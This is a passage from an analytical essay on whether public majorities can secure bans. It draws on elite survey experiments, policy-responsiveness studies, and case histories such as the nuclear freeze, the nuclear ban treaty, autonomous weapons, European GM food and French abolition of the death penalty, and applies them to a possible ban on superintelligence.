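The remaining memo concerned retaliation after North Korea fires two nuclear missiles, at an American or British carrier group and at the South Korean port of Busan, killing more than 40,000 people. Respondents were more willing to advise a nuclear response than in the Iran scenario, and the poll made less difference, about 9 to 11 points. The effect was statistically significant only among the British employees, as the article's introduction and discussion make clear despite a misprint in its results section. The three samples shifted by similar amounts, so the poll's effect may not really differ between them.

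In an interview for Oxford DPIR's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*, Sukin concludes that strategy and doctrine may dominate once someone has broken the nuclear taboo. If AI followed a similar pattern, public opposition would restrain a government least when it believed a rival was already building superintelligence, which is when the temptation to follow would be greatest.

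The India result is more encouraging. Participants expected foreign leaders to heed public opinion at home, so they found a government's threats more credible when its public supported them. The same might be true of promises. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states may both race only because neither trusts the other to pause. A large American majority for restraint could make an American promise to pause easier to believe. But the experiment tested threats by a democracy, and the researchers doubt that observers would give public opinion in China or Russia the same weight.

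The study led to an argument with anti-nuclear campaigners. Florian Eblenkamp of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons responded to it on social media and then in writing, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article "Atomic Responsiveness"*. Herzog (2026) replied in *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, discussing the research design and its interpretation and calling for boundaries between analysis and advocacy.

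The finding could help or hurt any campaign that relies on public disapproval of the bomb. If officials listen to the public, a public that wants a strike makes one more likely. Campaigners could accept Sukin's conclusion that public education and messages reinforcing the norm may help restrain leaders.

### Other elites and other wars

Experiments on conventional force have produced effects of about the same size. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, asked current and former members of the Israeli parliament whether to attack terrorist bases in Lebanon. Support for the attack was 16 points higher when the public was in favour. Chu and Recchia found a 19-point effect among British parliamentarians asked about patrols in the South China Sea. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, found a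 similar effect among unelected advisers. American officers were 15 points more willing to support an operation in Somalia when the public backed it.

Four research teams found effects of 15 to 23 points with different elites and different crises, which is fairly strong evidence that the effect is real. But the Israeli scenario described a public that was organised and angry. Its exact wording, printed in the *Supplementary Information For "Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies"*, told members that more than 75 per cent of voters took one side, that the media had covered the crisis extensively, and that citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives. A majority that expresses its view only in polls might have much less effect.

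The scenario also described a divided security establishment, just as the Iran memo described a divided government. When experts disagree, either choice is respectable and public opinion can be the deciding factor. None of these experiments tested whether public opinion can move elites who are nearly united against what the public wants. AI elites are divided over whether to slow down but mostly reject a ban, so the experiments give more reason to expect public influence on a slowdown than on a ban.

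Only 87 of the 288 members the researchers contacted took part, and 76 per cent of those had already left the Knesset. They had no seat to lose, although they told the researchers that defying the public would be very damaging politically.

### Do majorities get the laws they want?

A legislator can say a poll moved them and still vote the other way, so political scientists also compare public opinion with the laws that governments pass. In the best-known comparison, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and among the richest tenth, and recorded the positions of powerful interest groups.

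Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income Americans, taken alone, predicted policy quite well. When they added the views of affluent Americans and interest groups to the model, the influence of middle-income Americans fell almost to zero. They concluded that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but mainly because richer people want it too.

Critics have challenged this conclusion. Omar Bashir pointed out that the full model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so most of what decides policy lies outside it. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. In the other 185 cases, the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle, 53 per cent of the time against 47 per cent. Peter Enns added that if the two groups' opinions move together, policy will follow the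 middle whichever group has the influence.

These objections weaken the claim that the public has no influence. They do much less to weaken Gilens and Page's finding that American government favours the status quo, which matters more for a ban. When a narrow majority wanted a change, it happened about 30 per cent of the time, rising to about 43 per cent when 80 per cent wanted it. Banning superintelligence would be a change, so on this record even an 80 per cent majority would have less than an even chance of getting a ban within four years.

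Foreign policy may be harder still for the public to influence. Jacobs and Page compared officials' views from the 1970s to 2002 with those of the American public, business leaders, labour leaders and experts. Business leaders seemed to have the most influence and the public little or none. A ban on superintelligence would be partly foreign policy, and the businesses it would affect are among the country's largest.

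Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated opinion on 39 policies in each American state and found that state law matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on issues that attracted a lot of attention. Pepper Culpepper explains why in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011): when few voters are watching, politicians rely on companies' expertise and lobbying, but companies lose that advantage when an issue becomes prominent. Few voters name AI as their top issue, so for now the majority who favor restraint put little pressure on politicians.

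### What politicians think voters want

Politicians can respond only to the opinion they perceive. Broockman and Skovron asked 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014 what their constituents thought about issues such as gun control. Politicians of both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated support for conservative positions. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes found similar errors among senior staff in Congress. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged their constituents more. AI companies lobby Congress heavily, so staff might also misjudge what constituents think about AI, though neither study covered AI.

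Telling politicians what their constituents think sometimes changes how they vote. During a special session in New Mexico in 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Kalla and Porter offered 2,346 state legislators a website showing opinion in their districts, but only 11 per cent looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

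The two results are compatible. In New Mexico, the representatives received one number about a bill they would vote on within days, whereas the website covered many issues and required some effort. In a similar experiment in Tanzania, researchers directly told half of a group of elites what ordinary citizens had concluded about natural gas policy after several days of study and debate. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, reports that this moved those elites towards the citizens' view. Many experts had doubted that ordinary people could contribute anything useful on such a technical subject, an objection that also comes up with AI.

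All the experiments used a single, unambiguous majority. Nobody could give a legislator one such number about banning superintelligence, because support for a ban ranges from 21 to 68 per cent depending on the question. A legislator who wants a ban can accurately cite the September 2026 poll on the Sanders–Casar proposal, and one who prefers standards can accurately cite the June survey in which voters did too, so neither would have to change position.

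### When leaders shape opinion

Leaders and experts can also change what the public thinks, through signals called elite cues, which makes it harder to show that politicians followed the voters. In field experiments by Broockman and Butler (*How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*), sitting American state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue. Many constituents adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave hardly any reasons, and they did not think worse of the legislator. If voters are this forgiving, defying them is less politically damaging than the Knesset members believed.

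Warnings may change public opinion more than endorsements do. In a 2012 survey of 5,500 Americans, opposition from senior officers cut support for using force abroad by 7 points, while their endorsement raised it by 3, according to CNAS's *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013). The heads of the main AI companies have warned that their own technology could threaten humanity's existence. Some of the majority support for restraint may therefore result from warnings by the people a ban would restrain, although it is hard to say how much.

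People might keep to a strong norm even when political leaders speak against it. *The Trump Taboo Test* (Gelpi and Assaf) tested this with 1,567 American adults in the week before the 2016 presidential election. Donald Trump had broken with decades of agreement between the parties by saying that allies such as Japan might get nuclear weapons and that he might use nuclear weapons against Islamic State (ISIS). Each participant read a news story, based on real coverage, in which a Republican candidate either criticised the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was an ordinary Republican position, or supported one of Trump's two unusual ideas. The candidate was Trump in half the stories and Paul Evans, an invented candidate for the Senate, in the other half.

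Trump was no more persuasive than Evans, so the researchers combined their results. The table shows how Republicans answered.

| Republicans who said that | After the story on the Iran deal | After the story on the same subject as the question |
|---|---|---|
| the United States should be willing to use nuclear weapons first | 40% | 32% |
| they favoured a nuclear strike on ISIS | 44% | 43% |
| preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was "very important" | 77% | 57% |

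The criticism of the Iran deal persuaded Republicans. Of those who read it, 78 per cent said the deal made the world less safe, compared with 57 to 63 per cent of those who read one of the other stories. The same kind of message did not persuade them on nuclear first use, so Gelpi and Assaf infer that Republicans who held the norm against first use had internalised it.

That may be too strong. Trump had been talking about nuclear weapons for months, so the people he could persuade might have changed their minds before the survey. About 38 per cent of Republicans accepted first use in principle. Respondents also read only one article, which is a weak substitute for hearing a president repeat a message for years. Evidence from Russia gives the conclusion some support, though. State media and politicians there have talked about nuclear strikes since the invasion of Ukraine, but Peace Research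 Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO did not change significantly.

The fall from 77 to 57 per cent is the result most relevant to AI. Republicans who read that allies should have nuclear weapons did not turn against the goal of eliminating them, but many stopped considering their spread very important. A president who keeps saying that America must win the race to superintelligence might have a similar effect. Polls that asked only whether people favoured restraint would still show a majority, even as the issue became an even lower priority for voters. Because policy depends so much on salience, that could be enough to protect the companies.

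Leaders can also avoid seeking public consent. The political scientist Maxey, writing about the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, argues that public opinion itself is less of a challenge for American democracy than how elites misuse or bypass it. The September 2026 accord between the White House and the AI companies needed no vote in Congress, so no legislator had to explain a position on it to voters.

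### From the voters to Congress

Tomz and colleagues distinguish two ways elections give the public influence. Politicians in office may respond to opinion because they fear losing, or voters may replace them with people who already share their views. To test the second, the researchers showed Israeli and American citizens pairs of imaginary parties or candidates with randomly varied characteristics. Security policy affected people's choices as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. Voters will choose based on security policy when somebody presents it to them, but in a real election it has to compete with everything else they know about the candidates.

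The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent issue. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. It reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, on electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. These complaints are about AI that already exists, so a candidate could take the popular side on all of them without having any view on superintelligence.

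Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. Those records are hard to interpret in a landslide, because the candidates a group backed might have won or lost anyway. Politicians who kept their seats may be less careful about drawing conclusions. If they believe a colleague lost her seat because she took the industry's money, they have a reason to keep their distance from the industry, whether or not they are right.

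Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely after the election. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Even a more responsive Congress might not pass a ban, because the main bills before it would regulate frontier AI, and voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban. If legislators followed the polls, they would probably start with standards and prohibit superintelligence only if no developer could meet them.

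Company heads are further from voters than anyone in these experiments. They aren't elected, and few of their customers would know which products to boycott. Public opinion reaches them mostly through legislators, and perhaps through employees, who are members of the public and hard to replace. The experiments on civil servants suggest that people may respond to public opinion even when their jobs aren't at risk, but a civil servant's job is to serve the public, while a chief executive must also answer to investors.

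### Direct votes

Voters can sometimes make the decision themselves. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. They sided against the data centres almost everywhere. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

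Voters stopped the companies from building, which is closer to a majority imposing its will than anything that has happened in Congress. However, opponents mostly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, complaints they would also have had about other industrial projects, such as an aluminium smelter.

Broader fears about AI may have contributed to the votes, since offering AI safeguards reduced support for local bans in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. For some voters, a data centre may be the only part of the AI industry they can vote on. The ballot results don't show how many people voted because of these broader fears, since the measures were only about data centres.

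Local refusals will probably have little effect on superintelligence. A company that one town turns away can build in another, and enough refusals would make computing power slower and more expensive to get without prohibiting any use of it. Similarly, people wouldn't take a ban on building a factory as a rule about what the factory makes.

A statewide vote could go further. In about two dozen states, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, citizens can write a law and put it on the ballot. Campaigners in California need signatures equal to 5 per cent of the votes cast for governor at the last election. If the measure passes, the legislature cannot amend or repeal it without voters' approval, unless the measure itself allows that. In principle, a majority of California voters could prohibit the development of superintelligence in their state even if the governor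 and every legislator objected.

Companies can use ballot initiatives too, and they have more money. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million campaigning for Proposition 22 in California, which exempted them from treating their drivers as employees, and 59 per cent of voters supported it. A campaign on that scale against an AI ban would test whether people still want one after months of hearing about jobs, medical research and China. Congress could also override a state ban, and a developer could train its models in another state, such as Texas. Courts and state officials would have to enforce the law, so even a ban passed by direct vote would need some cooperation from elites.

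## What happened to earlier majorities that wanted a ban?

In 1982, ten US states held referendums on a similar proposal, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop making nuclear weapons. Voters in nine states approved it, but the two governments never agreed to it. Polls have since shown majorities for a treaty banning all nuclear weapons and for another banning weapons that choose their own targets, but leading military powers have refused both. European shoppers who disliked genetically modified food had much more success. In France, parliament abolished the death penalty when most voters wanted to keep it, so leaders were trying to establish a norm without public support.

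Four questions help compare these cases. How large and stable was the majority? Who could refuse the ban it wanted? What, if anything, changed how the people in charge acted? Did a norm result?

### The American nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign chose its demand with public opinion in mind. In the late 1970s, American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. The historian Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged them in December 1979 to ask both sides to stop instead. She told them that if they did, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

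Five polls in 1983 found that an average of 72 per cent of Americans supported a nuclear weapons freeze and 20 per cent opposed it. Six polls in 1982 had found almost the same. Nearly a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and more than 2.3 million signed petitions. The referendums that autumn covered about a third of the American electorate. In New Jersey, 66 per cent voted yes, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*.

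But these votes could not bring about a freeze. The New Jersey question, reprinted in *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, was non-binding and only directed a state official to send the results to the president and the leaders of Congress. A freeze required an agreement with the Soviet government, and President Reagan, who would have had to negotiate it, wanted to build more weapons. His administration sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. He told reporters that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

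A freeze resolution failed in the House of Representatives by only two votes in the summer of 1982, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, a television broadcast from that autumn. In December, Congress held up money for producing the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credit the freeze movement with this vote and write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons programme.

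The House finally passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the Republican majority in the Senate defeated a similar one. About three weeks after its freeze vote, the House approved money for the MX missile. Because the resolution was not binding, House members could vote for it to please freeze supporters and still fund a missile that an actual freeze would have stopped.

The Democrats put the freeze in their platform for the 1984 election, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states with 59 per cent of the vote. If opinion on the freeze had not changed much since 1983, around three in ten voters must have favoured it and also voted for Reagan, who had blocked it. The freeze campaign shrank soon afterwards.

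Wittner nevertheless considers the freeze campaign a success. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. From 1985 he had a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev, who often met Western campaigners and said his thinking had absorbed their demands. Both countries then made large cuts to their arsenals.

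There is good evidence that the campaign affected Reagan's language, because he changed it within weeks of the resolution and had an obvious political reason to. It is harder to credit the campaign with the treaties. The first major one came in 1987, when the movement had already faded. If pressure from American voters had been enough, an agreement should have come between 1982 and 1984. Gorbachev's rise explains the timing better. He said he had learned from the campaigners, and he may have, but he also had good reason to flatter the Western public. Reagan himself had long disliked relying on nuclear weapons for defence. In March 1983 he proposed a system to shoot down incoming missiles, which offered voters a different way to escape nuclear war and took away some of the campaign's momentum.

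The freeze movement did not create a norm against making nuclear weapons, but one part of the freeze later became law. In 1992, Congress passed a moratorium on American nuclear tests, which President George H. W. Bush opposed. Mark Hatfield, who helped write it, had introduced the freeze resolution in the Senate with Edward Kennedy ten years earlier. The movement had helped create a group of legislators who kept working on the issue after most voters had stopped thinking about it.

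### The treaty against nuclear weapons

Forsberg asked for a halt by both superpowers because she expected Americans to reject a halt by the United States alone. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has the same difficulty, since a country can join it while its rivals stay out.

Polls that ask about the treaty in general find large majorities for it. In late 2020, YouGov surveys commissioned by ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, asked about 1,000 people in each of six NATO countries (Belgium, Denmark, Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) whether their country should join. All six governments were against joining, but in most of the countries fewer than 10 per cent of respondents agreed with them. PAX's *Majority of the Dutch say that The Netherlands must join the Ban* reports Dutch support of 78 per cent, or 68 per cent if the United States pressed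 the country not to join.

Support for joining the ban regardless of what other countries do looks weaker when people can also choose conditional options. In September 2020, 1,603 Dutch adults judged several options separately and could favour more than one. Of these, 59 per cent supported joining only if all the nuclear-weapon states did, 48 per cent supported joining whatever other countries did, and only 13 per cent thought the Netherlands should never join. Because the nuclear-weapon states have vowed to stay out, the most popular option would have left Dutch policy unchanged for the foreseeable future.

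German opinion has also been unstable. In 2018, eight in ten Germans wanted their country to join the treaty (Horovitz and Onderco, 2023, *How Germans Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*). In 2016, 85 per cent wanted the United States to withdraw the nuclear weapons it keeps in Germany. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than half wanted them to stay, though support for withdrawal partly recovered the following year.

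*Hawks in the making* reports that Europeans surveyed in September 2020 had become more favourable to nuclear deterrence and more willing to use nuclear weapons by June 2022. Researchers surveyed the same people both times, so differences between samples don't explain this change. Horovitz and Onderco suspect that one reason Germans had rejected the weapons so firmly was that hardly anyone in politics discussed the possible drawbacks of giving them up. Even in 2019, only one in three Germans wanted to abandon nuclear protection altogether.

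Governments can also weaken a majority by arguing against the ban. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested this on 1,219 Americans in August 2019. Some respondents read one of three arguments that American officials had made against the treaty. Others received a "group cue", a signal that other people opposed it. In the control group, which received neither, about 65 per cent wanted the United States to join. The table uses the effects that Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reproduced from the original data.

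| Message against the treaty | Change in support | Support that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 points | about 46% |
| The United States needs the weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 points | about 48% |
| Group cue | −10.4 points | about 55% |
| The treaty would undermine the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | −8.4 points | about 57% |

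Each of the first two messages alone turned a clear majority into a minority. The last effect is less certain, because it is slightly less than twice its standard error. Daarstad and colleagues also found that women, who initially supported the treaty more than men, were easier to dissuade. The argument about protection lowered women's support by nearly 28 points and men's by 7.5.

None of the messages significantly affected respondents' general opposition to nuclear weapons, but respondents lost faith in the treaty as a way to get rid of them. Similarly, most American voters want AI under control but drop a ban when they can choose safety standards. The argument about weak enforcement was the most damaging, and opponents of a ban on superintelligence could easily use it too. However, respondents did not read any reply from the treaty's supporters. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023), in *Gender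 Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, also wonder whether the effects would be the same since Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine.

Public pressure has had a small effect on one NATO government. After Dutch campaigners collected more than 45,000 signatures, the Dutch parliament made the government take part in negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty. The Netherlands was the only participant to vote against the treaty. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the talks, and by June 2021 no NATO member had joined the treaty, according to The New York Times' *Support for a global pact banning nuclear weapons is growing within NATO* (2021).

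More than seventy states have joined the treaty since 2017, exceeding Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of the world's states, but the states that own nuclear weapons have not joined. A norm against possessing these weapons now exists among countries that did not have them. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026, with members agreeing to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing.

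### Autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, began before most armies relied on them. In principle, this should make a ban easier to achieve than nuclear disarmament, because governments would have less to give up.

The majority against fully autonomous weapons is moderate in size and has been fairly stable. In polls for Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against these weapons, Ipsos asked people how they felt about their use in war. Opposition was 56 per cent in 2017 and 61 per cent in 2018, according to *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that it was still 61 per cent two years later across 28 countries, with 21 per cent in favour. The coalition points out that majorities were opposed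 in Russia, Britain, the United States, China and Israel, though the Chinese and Israeli majorities were only 53 per cent. India was an exception in 2018, when half of respondents supported using the weapons.

The question, which Human Rights Watch (2021) quotes in full, explained what the weapons would do but gave no arguments for having them. In a summer 2025 survey, by contrast, University of Maryland researchers gave 1,202 American adults a briefing and the best arguments on both sides, which experts from each side had checked. Majorities of 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including that enemies might gain an advantage by using weapons the United States had given up. But 74 per cent still wanted the country to work for a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, according to the Program for Public Consultation's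 *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support was about the same in both parties and had fallen from 81 per cent in 2024.

This result qualifies the experiment on the nuclear treaty, since a majority that disappears when people hear only the government's side may persist after a fair debate. But the surveys differ in subject and method, and the fear of losing an existing arsenal may persuade more people than the fear of giving up a future one.

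The American government has not followed the 74 per cent. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations agreement with 128 member states. It works by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented members from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

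The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that governments had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. Both reactions are reasonable, because governments have agreed to write something down, but any of the main opponents can still refuse to make it law.

Most other governments side with the campaigners. JURIST cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's figure of 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents. In this case, elites in most countries agree with the public, and the opposition comes from a small group of elites whose armies would have to change their plans.

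In a working paper for the conference, the United States argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons, that governments could update non-binding rules more quickly, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. The last point is a serious one, since a more accurate weapon could kill fewer bystanders. American officials reject the rule that campaigners want, but they feel they must explain how such a weapon would protect civilians, which is a sign of an emerging norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's standard.

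Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Governments that wanted to ban land mines did this after talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban in 1996, and they had a treaty the next year. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute wants states to use processes outside the convention as well as within it. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel might still make the weapons disreputable, but it would not stop those countries from building them.

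### Genetically modified food in Europe

In the three weapons cases, people who wanted a ban had to persuade a government, but Europeans who disliked genetically modified (GM) food could refuse to buy it.

Their dislike was not inevitable. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. Later that year, shipments of American soya arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Soya was in a large share of processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. The modification helped farmers control weeds but gave shoppers no benefit. The British government had also just admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef, after years of saying beef was safe. Many people no longer trusted the authorities to say what was safe to eat.

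Opposition to GM food grew in most of the European Union during the late 1990s and persisted. In the European Commission's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 61 per cent opposed encouraging the development of GM food and 23 per cent were in favour. That majority is smaller than the one for the nuclear freeze.

Retailers changed first. In 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. In the spring of 1999, after weeks of alarming newspaper coverage, Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco made similar promises, and large manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé did the same for their British products. Tony Blair's government favoured the technology but could not make supermarkets stock GM food.

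A simple calculation shows why retailers gave way so fast. Suppose a supermarket keeps £4 of every £100 that customers spend, and cheaper GM ingredients would raise this to £4.10. If using them drives away more than about 2.4 per cent of customers, the supermarket loses money. The figures are invented, but supermarkets do work on small margins, and their customers can easily shop elsewhere. A small minority willing to switch can therefore change what a retailer does, especially if the other customers don't mind. The 61 per cent mattered mainly because it meant that hardly anyone would leave if retailers removed GM ingredients.

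Governments then made the change harder to reverse. The European Union stopped approving new GM products in late 1998, and in June 1999 five member states said they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the Union had required labels on food with more than 0.9 per cent GM content in any ingredient. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. The ruling made little difference because retailers still did not want to stock the products. Since 2015, member states have also been able to ban the growing of GM crops that the Union has approved, and more than half have used this power.

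A norm did result, but it covers roughly the food that shoppers can identify as GM. European supermarkets rarely sell food with a GM label, while European farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soya each year. The law requires no label on the meat, milk and eggs from those animals, so shoppers cannot tell the difference and put little pressure on anyone.

That is discouraging for a boycott of AI companies. Customers can see what a chatbot does, but not whether its developer is training a far more capable system in private. A developer also stands to lose much more by giving up superintelligence than a supermarket lost by changing its soya supplier. Labels or public audits would help customers learn what a developer is training, but wouldn't reduce what it stands to lose.

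### Abolishing the death penalty against majority opinion

France abolished capital punishment in 1981 because its new leaders thought it was wrong. During that year's presidential campaign, François Mitterrand said on television that he opposed the death penalty as a matter of conscience, although he knew that most voters disagreed. Within months of his victory, his justice minister, Robert Badinter, a lawyer who had defended men facing the guillotine, brought a bill to parliament. The National Assembly passed it by 363 votes to 117, with support from some of the conservative opposition, including the future president Jacques Chirac. In a poll published in *Le Figaro* at the time, 62 per cent of the French favoured the death penalty and 33 per cent opposed it.

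The majority could not stop abolition. Voters had no direct say in the law, and those who wanted executions evidently did not care enough about them to vote against Mitterrand. Low salience had protected Reagan in the same way, though the majority he faced wanted a ban. Abolition was also easy to carry out because the state only had to stop executing people, which it had done rarely and not since 1977.

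French leaders then strengthened the norm. France ratified a European agreement banning the death penalty in peacetime, and in 2007 parliament wrote abolition into the constitution. Most European governments now treat abolition as a condition of belonging, which is close to what Finnemore and Sikkink mean by a norm cascade.

Public opinion followed abolition slowly and incompletely. By the 2000s, polls usually found that most French people opposed the death penalty, but in a 2020 survey for *Le Monde* 55 per cent wanted it back. In Britain, parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965 and made abolition permanent in 1969, but about three-quarters of respondents to the British Social Attitudes survey still favoured the death penalty in 1986. Support first fell below half in 2014, almost fifty years after the suspension.

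Abolition may not have caused even this decline, because support also fell in the United States, which still has the death penalty. Gallup found that it dropped from 80 per cent in 1994 to just over half by the early 2020s. Falling crime and the discovery of wrongful convictions could have changed minds in all three countries. So leaders can keep a norm in force for decades without winning a lasting majority for it, and the nuclear taboo may have survived in a similar way.

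### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Majority | Who could refuse | What changed elite conduct | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | 72% for it, steady for two years | The president, the Senate and the Soviet government | Protest changed Reagan's language; the later treaties also needed Gorbachev | None against making the weapons |
| Nuclear ban treaty | 65% for it in the US and 78% in the Netherlands, but fragile | Every nuclear-armed state and its allies | Campaigners got the Dutch government to attend the talks, but not to join | Only among states without the weapons |
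| Autonomous weapons | 61% opposed to them across 28 countries | Any state in the convention | Little so far; governments are drafting a text | Not yet |
| GM food in Europe | 61% against encouraging it in 2010 | Each retailer, at the risk of losing customers | Fear of losing customers, then European law | Yes, for labelled food |
| Death penalty in France | 62% against abolition | Parliament | The convictions of leaders | Yes, with opinion following only in part |

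The size of the majority does not explain these results, since the freeze had more support than the resistance to GM food, and a majority opposed abolition. In both successful bans, nobody whose agreement was necessary had much to lose. Supermarkets could buy other soya at little extra cost, and French deputies gave up a punishment that the state hardly used. In each of the weapons cases, a ban needed the consent of governments that believed they would be weaker without the weapon, and those governments refused. They still made some concessions to the public, such as talks, softer language or a delay in funding.

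Going by this pattern, a ban on superintelligence looks more like the weapons cases, because the companies and governments that would have to agree to it expect to lose a great deal.

Austria is the best counterexample. In 1978 Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, much of industry and the trade union leadership wanted to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. Kreisky put the question to a binding referendum and lost by fewer than 30,000 votes, with 50.5 per cent against. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the plant never operated. Opposition to nuclear power has since become close to a national norm, and in 1999 Austria added the ban to its constitution.

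A bare majority therefore stopped a technology that the country's elites wanted and had already paid for. Some people probably voted no to hurt Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of that majority may not have opposed nuclear power. The result stood because the vote was binding and the government obeyed it. Switzerland is a similar but less costly case. In 2005, 55.7 per cent of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops, against the advice of the government and parliament. Parliament has since extended the moratorium several times, despite having first opposed it.

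These votes weaken the idea that elites must accept a ban before it can take effect. They fit better with the narrower claim that a majority needs a way to act without the consent of those who would lose from the ban. But Kreisky chose to hold the Austrian vote. Also, neither country was giving up something that a hostile neighbour could use against it. Austria could buy electricity abroad, and Swiss farmers were already growing no GM crops.

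The French case also has a counterexample. In June 1972, the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force. Gallup found that support for the death penalty rose from 50 per cent in March to 57 per cent in November, and about 35 states passed new death penalty laws. The court allowed executions to resume in 1976. A few judges could not establish a norm that both the public and most state legislators opposed, so the support of some elites is not always enough.

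Five cases are far too few to estimate how often majorities succeed, and they do not represent all the bans that people have wanted. They are well known because of a large campaign, a treaty or a famous vote. There would be little record of majorities that politicians quietly ignored, or of companies that gave way before anyone organised a protest. The campaigns against nuclear and autonomous weapons may also still succeed.

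A more serious problem is that all three failures concern weapons and neither success does. Governments may have refused because they had a veto, because they feared their rivals, or because voters trust them more on defence than on food. We cannot separate these explanations using these cases. To do that, we would need a binding popular vote against a technology that a government believed it needed to keep up with a rival. The freeze referendums came close, but they were only advisory. A ballot measure banning the development of superintelligence in California would be a much better test.
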